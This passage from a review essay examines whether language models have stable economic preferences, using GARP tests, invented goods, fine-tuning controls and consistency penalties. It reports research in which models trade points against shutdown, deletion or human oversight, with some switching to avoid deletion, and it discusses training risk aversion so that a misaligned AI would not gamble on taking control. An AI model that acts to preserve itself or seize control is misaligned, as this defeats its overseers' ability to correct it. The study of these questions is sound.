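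The "all or nothing" idea is a better explanation. A model that always picks the last bundle on the list spends everything on one good and passes GARP. But if it moves between the two ends without regard to the payoffs, its score can fall sharply. Putting everything on asset A when A returns $0.20 and B returns $0.80, then everything on B when the returns are reversed, gives a CCEI of 0.25. GPT-3.5-Turbo did choose the ends more often when it picked from a list. However, it still responded to prices, with correlations of about −0.5, and someone who cares only about the total payoff would also choose an end every time. Testing whether the phrase influenced the model would require counting how often it chose the end with the lower return.

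Equal splits are also common in newer models. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most models favoured them in games where one player divides money with another. Under a standard theory of fairness, their choices implied a stronger dislike of inequality than people usually show. Rewording the game to hide its social context moved the choices towards the highest payoff. A preference for fairness would explain this shift, because there is less reason to share when nobody else seems to be involved. The shift would also occur if the rewording removed a phrase that the models associate with sharing.

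Budgets with unequal returns can separate a real preference from a familiar answer. Suppose a model divides 100 points between itself and a stranger, and each point is worth $0.80 to the model and $0.20 to the stranger. A model that repeats "50-50" should split the points evenly, which gives it $40 and the stranger $10. A model that dislikes unequal incomes should lean towards keeping only 20 points, which gives each of them $16. With the original wording, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept about 80 points, which matches neither pattern.

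Famous gambles allow a similar test. In Allais's first question, lottery A pays $1 million for certain, and lottery B has a 1% chance of paying nothing. If an experimenter changes only that "nothing" to $1.1 million, B always pays at least as much as A and may pay more. A model that still chooses A is repeating the well-known answer. This change reveals recall because it makes the usual answer a plain mistake, whereas changing every number, as Ge and colleagues did with other classic gambles, makes recall less likely.

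### Copying preferences for invented money

Invented goods should rule out memorised answers, because the training text contains none about them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct were told that the currencies belonged to the same country and had equal value, but that people treated them differently. The models then chose between a guaranteed amount of one currency and a lottery paying either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

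In the first study, the prompt gave real evidence of a preference by stating, for instance, that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In the second study, it stated that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which they would do even if they thought the two currencies equally good. Other versions swapped the currencies. Each study had 400 sessions, 100 for each combination of model and favoured currency.

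The models were more willing to take the certain amount when it came in the currency that people had chosen. In the first study, they followed the human preference in this way in 37.5% of sessions when the certain amount was 10, and still in 17.0% when it was 5, half the lottery's average payoff. The bias was about as large in the second study, where the human choices gave no reason for it. In its written answers, GPT-4o always described those choices as a preference for the chosen currency.

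Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy behaviour without working out what it implies. That is probably right, but the prompt in the second study stated that people "tend to treat them differently" before giving the choices as examples. A careful reader might infer a preference from that statement alone. Repeating the study without it would show how much of the bias comes from the choices.

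A model can pass consistency tests with copied tastes. Someone who values a Tana at half a Tenit, and cares only about average value, would choose 8 Tenits for certain over the lottery and the lottery over 10 Tanas. These preferences satisfy all the axioms of expected utility. If one sentence in the prompt can give a model these tastes, consistent choices don't show that the model had them beforehand.

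The other studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models first read about an experiment in which people had been either averse to losses or unusually keen to gamble. They then decided whether to accept coin tosses that would win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Qwen weighed losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about loss-averse people, and about 0.94 times as heavily after reading about keen gamblers. GPT-4o moved in the same direction, from about 1.24 to 1.07. It made no difference whether the experiment they read about had 43 participants or 10,583.

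Scientific papers that call loss aversion a bias also changed the models' answers. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains when given no paper, and 1.79 times as heavily after reading an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people. Part of this change came from the prompt, which told the model to use only the information provided. The result still matters for testing models on famous effects, because their training text includes many such papers.

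Copying could also explain why models resemble people. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model that gave the most common human answer would do this too. If 70% of people choose the first life, the common answer matches a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree 58% of the time.

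A taste learned from other people's writing can still be real. People acquire many tastes by imitation, and someone who learned to like olives from their parents really likes olives. The test is whether the taste also guides choices that nobody has described.

### Threats to the model itself

Human writing contains fewer stock answers about what an AI system should give up to avoid losing computing power. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, therefore had eight models play a game about such losses. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, and the prompt states that the model's goal is to maximise points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a penalty, at a level from 0 to 10: a period of shutdown, a chance of deletion, reduced computing power, restricted capabilities or human oversight. A sixth version instead offers free time for picking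 2.

The researchers tested eight models on six versions, for 48 combinations. They collected 50 answers at each of the 11 levels and sorted the combinations by how the choice of 3 changed as the level rose.

| Response to a rising level | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Large and gradual change | 1 |
| Clear switch at some level | 4 |
| Significant but weak or irregular change | 17 |
| No trade-off | 26 |

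They count the 5 of 48 cases in the first two rows as coherent preferences. The only gradual case was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched clearly in response to deletion, and GPT-4o did so in response to reduced computing power.

The figure of 5 in 48 probably understates how consistent the models were. A model that picks 3 at every level shows no trade-off, but it is consistent and is doing what the prompt asked. The classification is also strict about small reversals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from one extreme to the other in response to shutdown, but Mikaelson and colleagues classed the change as weak because it was irregular. With 50 answers per level, two neighbouring levels with the same underlying rate will often appear out of order by chance. They acknowledge that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

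Level 0 gives better evidence of familiar answers, because there is no penalty at that level. The curve fitted to GPT-4o's answers implies that it picked 3 only about 10% of the time even when the prompt specified no shutdown, and also when the free time for picking 2 was zero. The model seems to have reacted more to the words "shutdown" and "free time" than to the amounts.

The clearest switches are also open to question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept picking the third option, worth 3 points, until the chance of deletion reached 50%. If it was weighing deletion against points, it treated one point as worth a deletion risk of just under one half, which would make deletion only as bad as losing between 2 and 2.5 points. It may instead have followed a rule about risks that are "more likely than not". Raising the option's value to 30 points would separate the two explanations. A model that weighs points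 against deletion should accept a much higher risk, while a model following a 50% rule should still switch at 50%.

Mikaelson and colleagues made one such change by telling the models that this was the final round, so that a model had no reason to protect its ability to earn points later. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses hardly changed, which is evidence that they don't depend on future points. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, and the researchers read this as a sign that it had been protecting future points. But the estimated slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final-round test had a fifth as many answers, few enough to explain the loss of significance.

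### Do the choices extend to new cases?

Ajayi and colleagues argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little, and cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the view that such representations are easy to construct. They think the real test is whether the function extends to new cases. Their seven-step scales, described earlier, vary the quality or intensity of one feature and deliberately keep the number of items fixed. For example, a scale can run from a poor generator to an excellent one, with a single generator at every step.

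For each scale, they also fitted a simple formula to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. On a measure where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ordering, the formula averaged 91.8%, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the steps at random. So the steps influenced the choices, even though the models' win rates often dropped at some point along the scale.

A model can avoid such falls by giving a fixed answer. If it always prefers saving lives to a tax cut, the win rate for saving lives stays at 100% at every step, which counts as a pass. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best score for avoiding falls (80.1% with reasoning) but the smallest share of comparisons with a reliable trend (58.0%). Its average win rates were notably flat. Close comparisons, where an improvement could change the answer, reveal the most about a preference.

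Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The weakest results concerned religion and personal freedom, and the strongest concerned life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which would support the common-phrase explanation. The evidence for this is thin, with only one scale about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. They also argue that noise would have affected every subject equally, but noise produces more falls where a model is nearly indifferent than where it almost always gives the same answer.

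### Does a preference need an internal cause?

Even a complete record of a model's choices might not settle whether its preferences are genuine. A model that spends half its budget on each good, whatever the goods, prices or wording, has Cobb-Douglas tastes according to the as-if view used in revealed preference theory. On the realist view, a preference is a state inside the chooser that causes its choices, so the same model might have no preferences about the goods and just be following a rule about numbers.

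The as-if view requires a stable pattern, so a pattern that disappears when the prompt states prices differently does not count as a preference. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster treat a model's raw scores as utilities, but they also ask whether its default choices are stable enough to count as a preference. Under both views, then, a habit that depends on one familiar format is not a preference. The views differ only on whether a habit that persists through every change to the prompt is one.

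Every answer a model gives has some internal cause, even if the answer is a memorised phrase, so realists need to say which causes count as preferences. They could reasonably require that an internal state should carry information about what the options offer, and that changing it should change the model's choices in more than one kind of task.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for such a state in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that answers without written reasoning. The question was how it weighs sooner rewards against later ones. One of their methods, activation patching, has three steps:

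1. Run the model on two prompts that lead to different choices.
2. Copy the activity of one internal component from one run into the other.
3. Check whether the choice changes.

Patching and three other methods all pointed to components in the second half of the network. The researchers could also shift the model's choices toward either long-term or short-term answers. Adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity at one layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

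This is the kind of evidence that realists want, but the same model failed a simple test of whether its preference made sense. The researchers offered it $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline between one and five years that only the smaller sum could meet. The model chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time, because its answer depended on which option came first. Without a deadline, its choices had been stable when the order of the options changed. Several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the sum that could arrive in time at least 95% of the time.

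Finding information inside a model is also weaker evidence than changing its choices. In the same layers, Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read an unrelated quantity, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with more than 95% accuracy. The layer where they could best read the time preference was also a poor place to change it. An internal cause can therefore be real but have little effect on the model's choice when the layout of the question favors a different one.

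### A test battery

The following tests would help separate the four explanations. Each question should go to the model in a new session.

1. Use invented goods with different uses. Suppose a blick costs 1 point, a dorn costs 4, and the model has 100 points. If either one heats a room for an hour, the model should buy 100 blicks. If a lamp needs one of each, it should buy 20 of each. The "half on each" rule buys 50 blicks and 12.5 dorns in both cases. These two questions have right answers, so they test only whether the choices depend on the goods. A third pair, such as two foods with different flavours, leaves room for taste.

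2. Vary the wording and the prices separately. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) provides a pattern. It combines five paraphrases of a scenario with five levels of one quantity, such as the price of an unnecessary extra that an agent might sell to a pensioner, and repeats each of the 25 combinations 100 times. A stable preference should respond to the quantity and ignore the paraphrase. For budgets, the paraphrases should include both ways of stating a price.

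3. Predict choices at unseen prices. GARP is too loose for this. Suppose a model buys 20 units of rice and 40 of beans at the prices (1, 2), with 100 to spend. At the prices (2, 1), GARP allows any amount of rice up to 33⅓. A chooser with fixed spending shares would buy (10, 80), and one who always wants twice as many beans as rice would buy (25, 50). The experimenter should fit a utility function to half the budgets, write down its predictions for the others, and only then ask the model.

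4. Compare the predictions with those of simple choosers. These should include one that picks at random and one for each rule in the table of fixed rules above, as well as one that always picks the first or last option. If "half on each" predicts the model's choices as well as the fitted utility function does, the record gives no reason to credit the model with anything more.

5. Predict across formats. A utility function fitted to budgets should predict which of two bundles the model picks and which one it recommends to a user. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* describes a useful variation, in which GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between single tasks and also between pairs of tasks. Ratings from the single tasks should predict the choices between pairs, unless the tasks affect each other.

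6. Change the role. The experimenter should ask the same questions with no role, with two contrasting roles, and with a role that has no bearing on the goods. If the preference appears only under one role, it belongs to that character, and a user who writes a different prompt shouldn't rely on it.

The wording and format tests matter even for recent models. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models allocated medical care between two patients. A patient's race changed GPT-5-mini's decision 61% of the time, and 92% of the time when the same facts were given in moralised wording. The format mattered even more. Information about caregiving made the model choose the second patient 81 percentage points more often when it judged cases in pairs, but only 2.5 points more often when it judged them separately. Pairing may have drawn attention to the one detail that differed. DeepSeek V4 Flash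 showed no such drop, so the effect of format has to be measured for each model.

The budget part of the battery is practical to run, since three pairs of goods, five wordings and 50 sets of prices, with four repetitions of each combination, come to 3,000 short answers for each role. The battery also needs a check, because a test that every model fails would be as uninformative as one that every model passes. The best check would be to run it on a model that its developers have trained to have a known preference.

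## Can a known preference be trained into a model, and do the tests then find it?

A positive control is a test on a case where the experimenter already knows the answer. To run one here, an experimenter picks a utility function, trains a model to choose by it, and measures the model's preferences in the usual way. If the measurement recovers the function, a failure to find stable preferences in another model is more likely due to that model than to a flaw in the test.

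Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster ran such a control in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, meaning that they continued its training on a narrow set of examples. The task was again to choose between portfolios, and the utility function was the one they had used for measurement, μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation. They set β, the degree of risk aversion, at 0.0001 for one copy and 0.0045 for the other. The training worked as follows:

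1. Calculate the utility of both portfolios in a menu at the chosen β.
2. Multiply the difference by κ, which sets how decisive the model should be. The result is the target for the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B.
3. Compare the target with the actual gap between the model's raw scores for the letters A and B, and adjust the model to bring the two closer.

Suppose portfolio A has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, while B has 5% and 10%. If κ is 1, the target is 5 − 875β. This target is 4.91 for the bolder copy, which should choose A 99% of the time, and 1.06 for the more cautious copy, which should choose A 74% of the time. The training therefore specifies both whether the model should prefer A and how strongly. By the earlier estimates, the untrained model would have chosen A about 47% of the time.

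| | Untrained | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Standard error of β | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.000017 |
| Estimated κ | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Equal treatment of identical portfolios | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

The measurement clearly distinguished the two copies and came close to both targets. Buchanan and Foster write that each target lies within the 95% confidence interval, but the targets are about 4 and 3.5 reported standard errors from the estimates. These gaps are too small to matter for most choices.

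### Did the preference carry over?

The fine-tuned copies faced menus that had not appeared in their training, but the returns and standard deviations fell within the training ranges, so the copies only had to interpolate. The training portfolios had returns from 2% to 26% and standard deviations from 10% to 80%, while the test portfolios had returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

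Buchanan and Foster report results with other wordings only for untrained models. This is a serious omission, because the compact wording alone reduced the untrained Llama's estimated β to 0.00015, close to the bolder copy's target. Changing the wording moved the estimate almost as far as training did. It is therefore unclear whether the trained copies acquired a taste for risk that holds in any wording or learned how to respond to one prompt.

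The good scores in the lower half of the table are also weaker evidence than they look, because the training penalised the copies for the faults that the diagnostics measure: favouring a position, making cyclic choices, and changing their odds when a dominated third portfolio appeared. An earlier version of the training, which concentrated on the target odds, gave equally accurate estimates of β. But its scores for independence of irrelevant alternatives were only 0.355 for the bolder copy and 0.587 for the more cautious one, which means that the third portfolio changed the odds by factors of about 4.6 and 2.4. A model's risk aversion can therefore be estimated accurately even when its choices are inconsistent in other respects.

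A second control tested whether models can describe a preference they acquired through training. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give preset weights to the attributes of the options they compared. The models adopted the weights, and their answers about how much each attribute mattered to them correlated with the weights behind their choices. Without the fine-tuning, the same models gave answers almost unrelated to those weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so the fine-tuned models weren't just guessing what a sensible chooser would care about.

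### Penalising contradictions

Andrews proposes training a model to be consistent without choosing its preferences. A developer would generate budget or portfolio problems, collect the model's answers, and compute a penalty of 1 − CCEI for budgets or 1 − *E* for portfolios, where *E* is the score for subjective expected utility. The penalty needs no human labels, and a second model could search for problems on which the first model's answers are likely to be inconsistent.

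Andrews also suggests a penalty for inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. A trader could charge it 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The model would pay $1.10 and get back $1 whatever the weather. The penalty is the trader's guaranteed profit per dollar staked, here 0.05.

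Training proceeds by small adjustments, so a penalty is most useful if it shrinks gradually as the answers improve. This is why Andrews prefers the CCEI to a pass or fail on GARP, and to the money pump index, which can jump when a choice changes slightly. But the CCEI depends only on the worst cycle, so a model gets no credit for removing a smaller one. A language model also writes its allocation as text, which doesn't change smoothly as the model does, so developers would probably have to use the penalty as a negative reward in reinforcement learning.

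Andrews wants contradictions between paraphrases to count, so the developer would write the formal problem first, describe it in several ways, and pool the answers. This should correct faults like GPT-3.5-Turbo's sensitivity to how the prompt stated prices. But the CCEI would detect such a fault only indirectly, because two different divisions of the same budget don't violate GARP if both spend all of it. They lower the CCEI only if one of them conflicts with an answer at other prices. Repeating a budget also creates the exact ties that Andrews avoids by drawing prices at random. A developer could draw new prices for each wording, or penalise the difference between the two answers directly, although the penalty would also apply to a model that was indifferent between them.

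### What the penalty leaves open

Training on this penalty alone might produce a model that scores perfectly by splitting every budget evenly, regardless of the prices or goods. Andrews gives the broader warning that a perfectly consistent model can still have a terrible objective. He therefore recommends the penalties as a supplement to other training signals, which would have to teach the model a good objective.

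Andrews reports no training run, so we don't know whether the penalty works or what else it would change. Andrews does cite some encouraging evidence about probabilities. In 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues, training a model to forecast accurately also reduced contradictions among its forecasts, although the training didn't target them. There is less evidence about choices. As of March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* had found no study that ran GARP tests on models trained with newer methods, which relax the usual assumption that one scale of value explains people's comparisons of answers.

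### Learning from consistent consumers

Aguiar and Kashaev use GARP to generate training examples rather than as a penalty. Their model is Amazon's Chronos-2, which predicts how series of numbers will continue. It is not a language model and makes no choices of its own. They fine-tuned it on invented consumers, each of whom faced 50 budgets with three goods. For each budget, a program drew random spending shares until it found a set that kept the consumer's record consistent with GARP. The program made 50,000 consumers, 40,000 for training and the rest for checking the model.

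They then asked the model to predict real people's choices, using data from Ahn and colleagues' experiment with three securities. For each of the 154 participants, the model saw that person's first 35 choices and the prices of the later budgets. The table gives the average distance between the predicted bundle and the one the participant chose.

| Choices predicted | Random bundle | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Reduction in error |
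|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| Next 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| Next 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| Next 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

The gain is notable because only 20 participants satisfied GARP. Over ten choices, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33.

The gain may not have come from consistency. The invented consumers also spent their whole budget every time, and they tended to buy less of a good when its price was higher because their spending shares were random. Chronos-2 could have learned both patterns from consumers who violated GARP. Fine-tuning another copy on the same kind of random choices, without discarding the inconsistent ones, would show how much GARP contributed.

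The method could also work for language models, since a developer can turn invented purchases into text as easily as into numbers. The result applies less well to them, because Chronos-2 learned to continue the records of thousands of consumers with different tastes. That is useful for predicting what a client would buy, but a model that makes purchases itself needs one set of tastes that stays the same across sessions. Its training examples would all have to come from the same utility function, as they did for each of Buchanan and Foster's copies.

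### Is the CCEI a reliable target?

Aguiar and Kashaev raise three objections to Andrews's penalty. It might interfere with the rest of the training in unexpected ways, the developer has to decide how much weight to give it, and the CCEI may be too unreliable to serve as a target.

The evidence for the last objection comes from research on people. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) examined eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone's score is the same on both occasions and close to 0 if the differences between people don't persist. By the usual standard, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

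In one of their experiments, 148 people made 40 decisions about sharing money with a friend in each of three layouts, then repeated them all in a second session. The correlation between CCEI scores in the two sessions was 0.43 to 0.52 for the same layout, and the correlation between different layouts in the same session was about 0.4. For the participants whose choices Aguiar and Kashaev predicted, the correlation between two halves of the record was 0.41.

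Nitsch and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the small differences between people. If nearly everyone scores close to 1, a single mistake can change their ranking, though the score still distinguishes them all from random choosers. That would matter little to a developer, who needs to know whether a model has become more consistent, not how it ranks among similar models.

*Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* found a correlation of −0.03 between people's CCEI scores on two sets of choices, and similarity between people's scores did not explain the low correlation. The Houtman-Maks index had a higher correlation, 0.30, probably because it is less sensitive to a single bad choice. This suggests that a training signal for models would also be noisy if it depended on one stray answer. Averaging the penalty over many short batches of questions would help.

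### Learning the format of the test

A model that passes the tests after training may have learned to be consistent, or it may have learned what answers to such questions look like. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct evidence on which of these happens in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wanted models to be averse to risk because a misaligned AI system that is risk-averse might accept a modest payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on taking control. Their target was the utility function −exp(−0.01*x*), where *x* is an amount in dollars. Someone with this function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38.

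The researchers compared two ways of training four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Some copies learned from menus of gambles like those in the test, using three methods from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. For the other copies, which never saw such menus, the researchers wrote a description of a character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". A copy of the model with this description in its prompt acted as the teacher. A student copy without the description learned to match the teacher's probabilities in discussions of open-ended situations such as personal finance and grant-making.

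Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", removing the list of options, hiding the decision inside a larger piece of work, or requiring the model to act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained copies made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the copies trained on menus. The menu-trained copies had evidently learned a format, because when there was no list to choose from, they often answered in the style of their training examples and put the whole budget on the gamble.

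On the Gemma models, however, the menu-trained copies did at least as well as the character-trained ones, so training on menus doesn't always have this effect. The comparison also somewhat favours character training, because the researchers picked the best of twelve descriptions but had only three menu-trained copies of each model.

A model can also learn the direction of a preference without learning its strength. On gambles near the point of indifference, the character-trained Gemma 4 31B was too cautious every time. Many easier questions would not reveal this. In one published example, a model with $70,000 chooses between two gambles. The first has a 14% chance of losing it all and otherwise gains $28,000. The second has a 22% chance of losing it all and otherwise gains $890,000. Under the target function, the first is about as bad as a certain loss of $69,803, and the second about as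 bad as a certain loss of $69,849. The first is better only because the loss is less likely, so a model can answer correctly by always picking the smaller chance of a loss.

The training also made all four models more inclined toward immediate rewards, which was unintended. A test limited to attitudes to risk would have missed this.

No one appears to have trained a language model to have known tastes over goods and then checked whether a GARP test and a fitted utility function recover them. Such a control should include copies that ought to fail, such as one trained to split every budget evenly and another trained to switch between two sets of tastes depending on the wording. All the copies should be tested on goods, wordings and formats absent from their training. The copy that splits evenly would still have a CCEI of 1, so only the change of goods could expose it.
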